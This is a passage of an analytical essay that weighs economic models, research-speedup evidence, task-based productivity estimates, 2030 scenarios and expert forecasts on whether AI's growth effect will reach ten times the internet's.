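The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share authors as well as assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu also helped to build GATE, and Korinek co-wrote both the theory review and the 2026 simulation. The models do show that if machines can replace nearly all labour at a reasonable cost, growth stays at 2% only under special assumptions. They don't show whether or when machines will be able to do this. Trammell and Korinek looked for signs of it in the economic data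 and, as of 2025, found none. Growth was not rising, and capital still complemented labour. They add that such data might give little warning of an explosion that began in research.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies are the best place to look for an early warning, since they use AI most heavily in their own research. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published an unusually detailed record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any further training for particular uses, so lower is better. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76.

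The evaluation organisation METR then analysed the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws, which relate loss to training resources, would have suggested a slowdown.

The timing fits the idea that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but the cause of the acceleration can't be determined from the data. OpenAI could have spent more on computing, or its human researchers could have found better methods. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. That suggests better methods, but either humans or AI could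 have found them. Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so he presumably doesn't think it explains the fall in 2026. The faster trend also covers less than a year at one company.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) more directly tested one important research skill, choosing which experiments to run. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. Claude designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the work in every case. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, and models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This weakens the view that AI can write code but lacks the judgement to direct research. It also matters for the feedback loop,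 because a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the most likely limits on automated research. But eight contained problems cover only a small part of a laboratory's work, and using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently may not make a company progress 2.3 times as fast.

Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its overall progress by October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to extra computing power and investment in its organisation. A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an interview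 that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI's help in building its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, whereas an executive in an interview has reasons to sound optimistic. Both statements could be true, because a steady index could hide a large contribution from AI, just as the steady growth of the US economy could hide the internet's. AI clearly helps with AI research, and something at OpenAI has sped up a great deal, but nobody has yet shown that each round of improvement makes the next one larger.

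### Energy, factories and demand

Explosive growth would also need physical resources, but the limits on land and sunlight that sceptics point to are distant. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. Erdil and Besiroglu put the built-up share of habitable land at only about 1.5%, and conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold even if every unit of it needed as much land and energy as now. At 30% a year, that would take about 18 years.

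Limited natural resources could slow growth before they stop it. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy with a constant population and a fixed amount of land, where the steady growth rate equals the growth rate of technology divided by one minus capital's share of income. If technology improves by 1% a year and capital earns a third of income, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replace all labour, so that capital earns 95% of income and natural resources earn 5%, close to the upper limit of their share today, the economy grows by 20% a year. The fixed amount of land keeps growth from accelerating indefinitely, but growth is still more than ten times as fast.

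The calculation assumes that resources keep earning 5%. If machines and resources can't easily substitute for each other, the owners of land, energy and minerals will take a rising share of income as those inputs become scarce, and growth will slow to the rate at which engineers learn to use less of them. Such scarcity seems more likely to last a few years at a time than to be permanent. Rare-earth metals, for example, occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, and mining companies could extract far more of them if they had enough energy.

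Construction time is a more serious objection, because plentiful sunlight is no use until someone builds the solar panels and power lines. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investment and production reduce growth only slightly in their model. They also point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and at times reached 15%, so explosive growth of 30% would be only twice China's peak. That comparison is too generous, because China was copying richer countries' technology and could sell its goods to them, while a world economy growing at 30% would have to expand everything at once. Robots might build faster than people, but people will have to build the first robot factories. China's record is much stronger evidence that a large economy can grow by 4.5% a year, the rate at which AI would add ten times what the internet added annually.

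Finally, people might spend their higher incomes now and leave little to reinvest. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about saving, this would not prevent growth from accelerating when machines replace labour and keep improving. It could prevent acceleration if people became ever less willing, as they grew richer, to give up consumption now for more later.

People may also insist that humans provide some services, just as they still watch human chess champions although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu tested a pessimistic case in which consumers want humans to do a quarter of all tasks and don't readily accept more machine-made goods instead. If machines made everything else almost without limit, output would still rise eightfold. Over 30 years, that would average about 7% a year, which is well short of explosive growth. Ten times the internet's annual contribution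 would double output over the same period.

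## How far can tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth?

People may keep some work because customers want a person to do it, and other work for practical reasons. For example, no robot can yet rewire an old house. How much this slows growth depends on whether plenty of everything else can make up for a shortage of the work left to people.

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, the weakest part of a process limits the whole. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the model was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because its O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets, had turned brittle in record cold and leaked. Jones calls such parts weak links. His other examples are the supply chains that failed during the Covid-19 pandemic and the machines from the Dutch company ASML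 that chip factories depend on.

Computers are a larger example of the same thing. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones points out that its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix (a routine calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

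If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com years but has since fallen to 3.0%. The share fell even though firms use vastly more computing power than they did in 2000, which is good evidence that more computing was a poor substitute for other inputs. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a technology's share can also rise when firms find new tasks for it, and AI may take on new tasks much faster than earlier software did.

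### The arithmetic of weak links

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. When σ is 0.5, speeding up one task is like speeding up one part of a journey. If a traveller spends an hour driving to the airport and an hour in the air, making the flight instantaneous would halve her travel time, so she could make twice as many journeys but no more. If the flight took up only 2% of her travel time, she could make only about 2% more journeys.

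For other values of σ, economists use this equation:

output^((σ − 1)/σ) = sum of [weight of each task × (amount of that task)^((σ − 1)/σ)]

With σ below one the exponent is negative, so a task's term in the sum gets smaller as firms do more of it. In competitive markets, each term's part of the sum equals the task's share of total costs. Now suppose that machines supply unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a share *s* of costs, and that nothing else changes. The terms for those tasks fall to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old size. Solving for output gives:

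new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited and free | Gain in output if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the size of software in US GDP) | 2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 35% | 19% |
| 90% | 900% | 168% | 78% |

Most of the gain from automation comes late. With σ = 0.2, automating the first half of the economy adds 19%, and going on to 90% adds another 59 points. This is why Jones thinks machines have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much.

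The choice of σ can also determine whether AI passes the tenfold test. If σ is 0.5, unlimited automation of half the economy would double output, which would match ten times the internet's annual contribution for 30 years. If σ is 0.2, output would rise by 19%, which would pass only the easiest version of the test, a total gain of 12%. Jones appears to use 0.2 in his published essay, since Conversable Economist reports his calculation that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19%. But in his slides from May 2026, Jones says that unlimited software would make the country 2% richer because software is 2% of GDP, which is true only if σ is 0.5.

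Nobody has measured σ directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. One review of that literature finds an average elasticity of 0.3, and two more recent studies find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These figures should be upper limits on σ, because they also include firms giving machines tasks that people used to do, while σ covers only firms doing more of the tasks that machines already do. Jones and Tonetti therefore chose 0.3 in March 2026, after using 0.5 in slides that January, and a later version of the paper uses 0.2. All three values are defensible, so results that depend heavily on σ deserve little confidence.

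The formula also assumes that no workers change jobs, which makes the gains look too small. Jones and Tonetti apply it to all cognitive work, which they take to earn a third of US income. With σ = 0.3, unlimited automation of that work raises output by 18%. But the people who used to do it could move into the remaining jobs. If they all did, and there were as many of them as there are workers already in those jobs, the labour there would double. The same equation then gives a gain of about 48%.

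Such a move is easiest within a single job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on a client's aims and strategy. Becoming an electrician would be much harder for the lawyer, so the 48% figure is closer to a long-run upper limit than to a forecast. The figure also leaves out any extra investment or research that the higher output would pay for.

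### How much growth came from automation?

To include those effects, Jones and Tonetti built a model of the whole economy and fitted it to US data from 1950 to 2023. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper.

At the moment of the switch, automation adds nothing to productivity. A bakery buys a kneading machine once the machine costs no more than the baker's time, so on the first day it saves nothing. The gain builds up over the following years, because the machines keep improving while a person kneads dough about as fast as a person did in 1950. This leads to a simple equation:

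TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of growth. For US private business since 1950, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that the baseline was slightly below zero. Almost all of the growth therefore came from machines improving faster than people.

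Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the existing machines had kept improving. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become so productive at their old tasks that those tasks cost next to nothing. Nearly all spending would have gone to work that people still did by hand, so further improvements to the machines would have made little difference. In their January draft, they had concluded that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared. In the March version, the loss is 57% if σ is 0.1.

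The losses are smaller in individual industries, partly because their data start later. If automation had stopped in 1987, retail and software would have lost about half of their TFP growth up to 2017, carmakers 57% and computer makers 20%.

Nobody has a long record of which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti based these results on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

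The January draft called ChatGPT's estimates the "weak link" in the results and warned that the numbers would change. The March version still gives a milder warning. The concern is justified because if the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method could no longer show that automation contributed much to growth.

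The list of tasks may also introduce error, because Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to include only tasks that existed throughout the period. If many people have moved into kinds of work that didn't exist in 1950, 81% overstates how much of today's work machines do. They treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling a field with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox. This works well for farming but is less convincing for computer security.

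They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do well at tasks people find hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as walking. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these data.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti next run the model forward from about 2020, with part of output funding research into better machines. In the slow simulation, machines keep improving at the historical rate. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

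Growth speeds up in both, but in the slow simulation the effect is easy to miss. Average income in 2060 is only 13% above a path of steady growth, and annual growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075. The estimate has changed little between versions:

| Version | Income in 2040, compared with steady growth | Income in 2060, compared with steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, January 2026 | 4% higher | 19% higher |
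| Draft, March 2026 | 3% higher | 13% higher |
| Slides, May 2026 | 4% higher | 15% higher |

If the internet baseline of 0.25 points a year continued, it would add 5% over 20 years and 10.5% over 40. On these figures, AI looks about as important as the internet, nowhere near ten times as important.

But this comparison understates AI's effect, because the simulated gains measure only how much growth speeds up. The steady path already includes continuing automation, which by the paper's own accounting has supplied most past TFP growth, and AI may supply much of that automation in future. If growth would slip from 2% to 1.5% a year without AI, AI's whole contribution by 2060 in the March version would be about 38%, almost three times the published gain. That is still well short of ten times the internet's effect, although the half-point slowdown is a guess.

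In the fast simulation, income is 2.4 times the steady path by 2040 and 7.4 times by 2050, which would pass every version of the tenfold test except those based on all information technology. By May, Jones had raised the 2040 figure to 3.2. However, the March simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, which has not happened. US labour productivity has grown by about 2.1% a year since 2019. If the fast path began in 2026 instead, income would still be more than double the steady path 20 years later. Jones and Tonetti consider the two simulations extremes and expect something in between.

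Jones and Tonetti also tried three assumptions about the very long run. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If people always keep 3% of tasks, such as comforting a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten class, growth finally falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slow simulation, these three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years. Princeton (2026), summarising a talk by the two economists, accordingly gives 75 years as the delay before any explosion. Growth up to 2045 therefore depends much more on how fast machines take over tasks than on whether people always keep some of them.

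For the intermediate case, Jones and Tonetti boil the outcome down to a single number, Φ (capital phi):

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

If Φ is above one, growth eventually explodes. At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, with people improving by 0.5% and output growing by 3%, Φ is about one (0.95 by a more exact calculation). Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 at that rate would increase Φ to about 1.3. At the computer industry's automation rate of 4%, Φ is about two. Even when Φ is two, weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years.

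### Will AI follow the historical pattern?

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks that even the fast simulation is too slow. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the newest version he discusses. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn almost any task. In the past, engineers had to automate tasks one at a time, which left many difficult ones unautomated. McCluskey expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, which could take over many of the remaining tasks at once. He calculates that the slow simulation doesn't reach this point until the 2040s or later.

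McCluskey thinks the model would produce roughly his own forecast if Jones and Tonetti used his dates, so the dispute is mostly about robots. His evidence for those dates is mixed. He is right that we can infer little from 70 years of slow automation about a machine that can learn new jobs by itself. But he relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and METR measures mostly software work. Laboratory robots have become more dexterous, and McCluskey considers the remaining problems ordinary hardware engineering. Even if he is right, companies would have to build many millions of robots before the effect showed up in GDP.

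He also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. That overstates the case, because with a low σ, power stations would still limit output if they became the scarce input. But companies can build power stations much faster than people get better at nursing or wiring, so the economy could grow far faster than 2% a year and still have weak links.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of the past but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. One objection is that research in the model improves machines in general, whereas real companies would direct it at their own bottlenecks. If electricians were scarce, for example, a robot that could rewire houses would be very profitable. But inventors had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, and automation still took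 decades. Jones points to self-driving cars, which were still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Coey's objection would be stronger if AI made such research more productive as well as more profitable.

Coey thinks AI might increase how much progress extra research brings, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti describe this with the ratio λ/β, which they set at about one third, based on an estimate by Bloom and co-authors. If AI raised the ratio to one half, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode eventually even if automation continued at its historical rate. Their model also has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI much faster than it improves anything else. Such a loop would speed up the whole economy only if it also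 helped with the weak links.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, a kind of labour that firms could expand by investing in AI. This would change less than it seems to, because firms in the model can already buy more machines that completely replace people at some tasks. Digital workers would not help with a task that no machine can do.

His strongest objection is that the model leaves out people who use AI as a helper. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and people improve by only 0.5% a year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by "introspection". If AI made people better at the tasks that hold back the economy, for example by guiding a nurse through an unfamiliar procedure, the weak links themselves would get stronger. Since labour earns about 60% of income, an extra percentage point of improvement a year would add about 0.6 points to annual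 TFP growth, more than twice the internet baseline. Jones and Tonetti hold instead that a computer takes over a neighbouring task rather than making a person better at the original one, so the nurse's AI would have automated the task of remembering the procedure. On that view the help would show up as faster automation, and the historical rate would still be too low.

Firms can also get around a weak link by reorganising the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. Suppose AI can handle every step of an insurance claim except one in the middle. An employee then has to check the AI's work, do the missing step and hand the claim back. Once AI can do that step too, it can run the whole sequence, and the checking and handing over disappear. A small improvement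 in AI can therefore cause a sudden jump in productivity, which a model fitted to decades of smooth averages would probably miss.

Sometimes a firm can drop the difficult step. Airlines, for example, stopped issuing paper tickets, so they didn't need a robot to hand them over. The historical data already include many changes of this kind, so such changes count against the slow simulation only if AI makes them easier or more frequent. They are also much harder to imagine in a kindergarten, where parents pay mostly for someone to look after their children in person.

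## What do economic estimates and forecasters expect?

Simulations that run to 2060 depend heavily on assumptions about machines that nobody has built yet. Many economists forecast a shorter period, usually ten years. They list the tasks that AI can already help with, estimate the saving on each, and add up the savings. Even so, their answers range from about half the internet baseline to 14 times as much.

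### The lowest estimate and its revision

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who first circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, then:

TFP gain = those tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on them

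A bakery that spends 10% of its budget on bookkeeping, and cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20%, saves 2% overall.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would be used for about 4.6% of tasks and cut their costs by about 15%, which would raise TFP by 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The 4.6% comes from estimates that AI could speed up tasks making up 19.9% of GDP and that using it would be profitable for 23% of them (0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046). The 15% comes from a 27% saving on labour costs for those tasks, with labour making up 57% of all costs (0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.15). The internet baseline is 2.5% over ten years, so on this estimate AI would matter about a quarter as much as the internet did in its best years. However, the growth figures from those years mostly refer to labour productivity. On that measure, the economists Haskel and Corrado put Acemoglu's estimate at 0.12 points a year,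 about half the internet baseline.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and replaced three of its four inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could speed up | 19.9% | 60% | A study that rated abilities instead of tasks |
| Part of those tasks on which AI pays | 23% | 50% | Computing gets 22% cheaper each year |
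| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | A study of programmers, and later results from customer service |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | None |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | |

No single change is much larger than threefold, but together they raise the result almost tenfold, to 0.68 points a year. Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points across the inputs they considered plausible.

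The 60% is the weakest of the new inputs, because the study behind it counted tasks without weighting them by their share of GDP. The 50% is easier to defend, because Acemoglu's 23% came from a study of computer vision (software that analyses images) at the prices of the time. Using that figure for a whole decade assumed that AI would not get cheaper.

Korinek and colleagues estimate, from data on the use of Anthropic's Claude, that AI already affects tasks that make up about 14% of the economy's work, three times the 4.6% Acemoglu expected after ten years. But workers use AI only about a tenth of the times they do those tasks, so AI has a part in roughly 1.4% of all work. Two years into Acemoglu's decade, this is only slightly ahead of steady progress towards 4.6%. His list of tasks is out of date, but his forecast of actual use could still be about right if adoption stays slow.

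The 27% saving is harder to judge. It is the average from two early studies in which chatbots helped customer-service staff and analysts. Neither study covered agents that can do a day's programming with little supervision. But Korinek and colleagues' figures from field trials and leading firms also imply savings of only about 26–36% per task. Conversations with Claude suggest a saving of about 80%, but nobody knows how much of that would remain in ordinary workplaces, where people have to check the results and fit them into other work.

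The formula also leaves out new products and AI's help with research, and it is accurate only for fairly small changes. These omissions probably make the estimates too low. But Aghion and Bunel mention that a few large companies control much of the data and computing power AI needs and could keep new competitors out. Leaving this out could make the estimates too high.

Aghion and Bunel's second method is based on past technologies rather than tasks. If AI raises productivity as much as IT did in the United States from 1996 to 2007, it will add 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. If it does as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 points. This method can't be used to predict whether AI will raise productivity more than IT did, because the first figure assumes that their effects are equal.

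Other estimates differ almost as widely. *Miracle or Myth?*, a study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates 0.4–0.9 points a year, allowing for links between industries. The economist Jonathan Haskel extrapolated from investment in software, research and other intangible assets. His central estimate is as much as one point in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a summary of his talk by the Canadian research institute MS2Discovery. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs forecast just under 1.5 points a year for a decade, starting once most businesses have adopted AI (quoted in Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*). The consulting firm McKinsey's 2023 figure of 3.5 points is the highest in Haskel and Corrado's comparison.

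| Estimate | Addition to annual labour productivity growth | Multiple of the internet baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.12 points | 0.5 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.4–0.9 | 1.6–3.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | 0.8–1.3 | 3–5 |
| Haskel, for the United States | up to 1 | up to 4 |
| Goldman Sachs | just under 1.5 | 6 |
| McKinsey | 3.5 | 14 |

Only McKinsey's figure reaches ten times the internet's annual contribution. Most of the other estimates put AI's contribution at between one and a half and six times the internet's, and they don't account for AI that speeds up its own development. They are also higher for the United States than for other countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, expect gains up to 50% smaller in the other G7 economies.

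### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, who include Charles Jones, built the same arithmetic into a model of the US economy up to 2030. The productivity part is:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of those done with AI × gain per task

In the substantial scenario, this comes to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The last factor is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which means that the same spending gets 57% more done. The scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and then diverge.

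| Assumption | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
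| New human tasks for every 100 automated | | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The 50 new tasks in the modest scenario match what happened in 1987–2017, when new work offset about half of the work machines took over. The lower figures are assumptions.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales or office jobs, and AI directly affects only their tasks. Other workers, such as electricians and cleaners, benefit indirectly. For example, cheaper design work leads to more building. The division is crude, since it puts surgeons in the same group as telemarketers.

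As firms automate cognitive work, some of the people who did it have to look for other kinds of jobs. In the modest scenario, their search is only 17% as effective as it would be in their own field, a figure based on normal times. In the other two scenarios, it is 8% and 4% as effective. Cognitive wages fall too slowly for everyone to find work at once, so automation causes some unemployment as well as lower wages.

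| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages of cognitive workers | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages of all other workers | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
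| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also add equipment. In the extreme scenario, TFP is 13% above the no-AI path and the capital stock is 56% above it.

Workers as a whole gain almost nothing in that scenario, because 45% of the larger economy is about as much money as 60% of the smaller one. Nearly all of the increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher than it would be without AI. Total pay in cognitive jobs falls by 31%, while total pay in other jobs rises by nearly the same dollar amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Social Security and Medicare,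 the US programmes for pensions and older people's health care, together cost about that much.

Even the substantial scenario would be unusual, because the labour share would fall by four points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

These results depend strongly on two assumptions that economists have not settled. One is how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. If they respond a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario shrinks to 21% and the average wage ends up 9% below the no-AI path. If they supply unlimited capital at today's return, the GDP gain is 43% and the average wage ends up 30% above that path.

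The other is how quickly cognitive wages adjust when demand falls. If they adjust immediately, they drop by 42% in the extreme scenario, and total unemployment is only 3.1%. If they barely adjust, they stay slightly above the no-AI path, and unemployment reaches 15.2%. The headline figure of 11.9% is therefore less certain than the conclusion that cognitive workers would lose a lot, through either lower pay or lost jobs.

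Korinek and colleagues list many things the model leaves out, including advances in robotics (the main reason it stops in 2030), government responses, financial crises and catastrophes. Laid-off workers in the model don't cut their spending, which would cause further layoffs, and anyone who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage in the new one. Both simplifications make the transition look easier than it would be. But AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% in the extreme scenario, because research in the model never leads to more automation. Korinek and colleagues think the 0.6% figure is probably too low.

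Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that several outside economists who commented on a draft agreed with that criticism but disagreed with each other on other points. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some saw the extreme scenario as only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario already understated what the data show.

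Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. By 2030, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees, and 39% expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, while 40% thought it never would. Respondents answered questions about AI's abilities, its use and how hard displaced workers would find it to get a new job, but did not forecast GDP themselves. The researchers entered these answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario.

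That result is based on the 3,259 people who answered all the questions about 2030, and the results for the middle half of them ranged from 3% to 19%. It also depends on how the researchers asked about AI's abilities. They inferred from the survey's list of eight tasks that the typical cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do 71% of knowledge work. When they asked these workers about their own working hours, the median answer was 27%. With that figure, AI's abilities would be below the level in the modest scenario, and the GDP gain might be closer to 3%.

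### How many times the internet?

At the internet baseline, productivity growth would add about 1% to GDP in four years. Compared with that, the three GDP gains would make AI about 1.6, 8 and 32 times as important as the internet by 2030. These ratios roughly fit Anthropic's own description of the modest scenario as like the internet and the substantial one as bigger than either the internet or the railway.

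These multiples overstate AI's relative effect in one respect, because its GDP gains include growth from a lot of extra equipment, and estimates for the internet leave out much of that growth. Comparing TFP instead gives multiples of about 0.7, 3 and 13. The choice of baseline matters just as much. IT as a whole added about 0.7 points a year to the acceleration of the late 1990s, and the three GDP gains are 0.6, 3 and 12 times as large as that. Neither the AI nor the internet estimates include free services or other benefits outside GDP.

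Four years are also too few to judge an effect over 30. For AI to have ten times the internet's effect, GDP in 2045 would have to be about 78% higher than it would be without AI. After the substantial scenario, AI would have to keep adding about 3.3 percentage points to annual growth for another 15 years, almost exactly its pace in the scenario's last year. After the extreme scenario, two points a year would be enough. If AI kept adding the modest scenario's 0.4 points a year, GDP would be only about 8% higher in 2045, the same gain the internet would have produced in 30 years at its best pace.

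### What forecasters think

The scenarios don't include probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asks for them directly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

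In one question, LEAP comes close to asking whether AI will matter ten times as much as the internet. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, and each level stands for about ten times the impact of the one below. Credit cards are at level 7, for technologies of the decade. Silver puts the internet and electricity at level 8, for technologies of the century. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

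The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts imply about a one-in-three chance that AI will have at least ten times the internet's impact by 2040, five years before Jones's period ends. Experts still consider a technology in the internet's class the most likely outcome.

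Because the scale is logarithmic, the average outcome is much larger than the most likely one. If level 8 counts as one internet, the expected impact is 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or about 14 internets. Level 10 accounts for four fifths of that, and the levels below 8 add almost nothing. So someone could think that AI will probably be about as important as the internet and also that its expected importance is more than ten times greater.

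That calculation depends on a more literal reading of the scale than most respondents probably had. They chose between descriptions such as "technology of the century", and probably few of them compared quantities of impact. Each level also covers a wide range, since electricity and the internet share one. Most importantly, the scale rates social change of any kind, good or bad. A catastrophe caused by AI could score 10 and destroy GDP, while a world in which AI doubled output might still look to many people like level 8. The survey is good evidence that experts take seriously the possibility of a much larger effect than the internet's, but it does not forecast economic growth.

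Among experts who took part both times, the average expected level also rose, from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. For superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the scale is logarithmic, that increase means more than double the impact.

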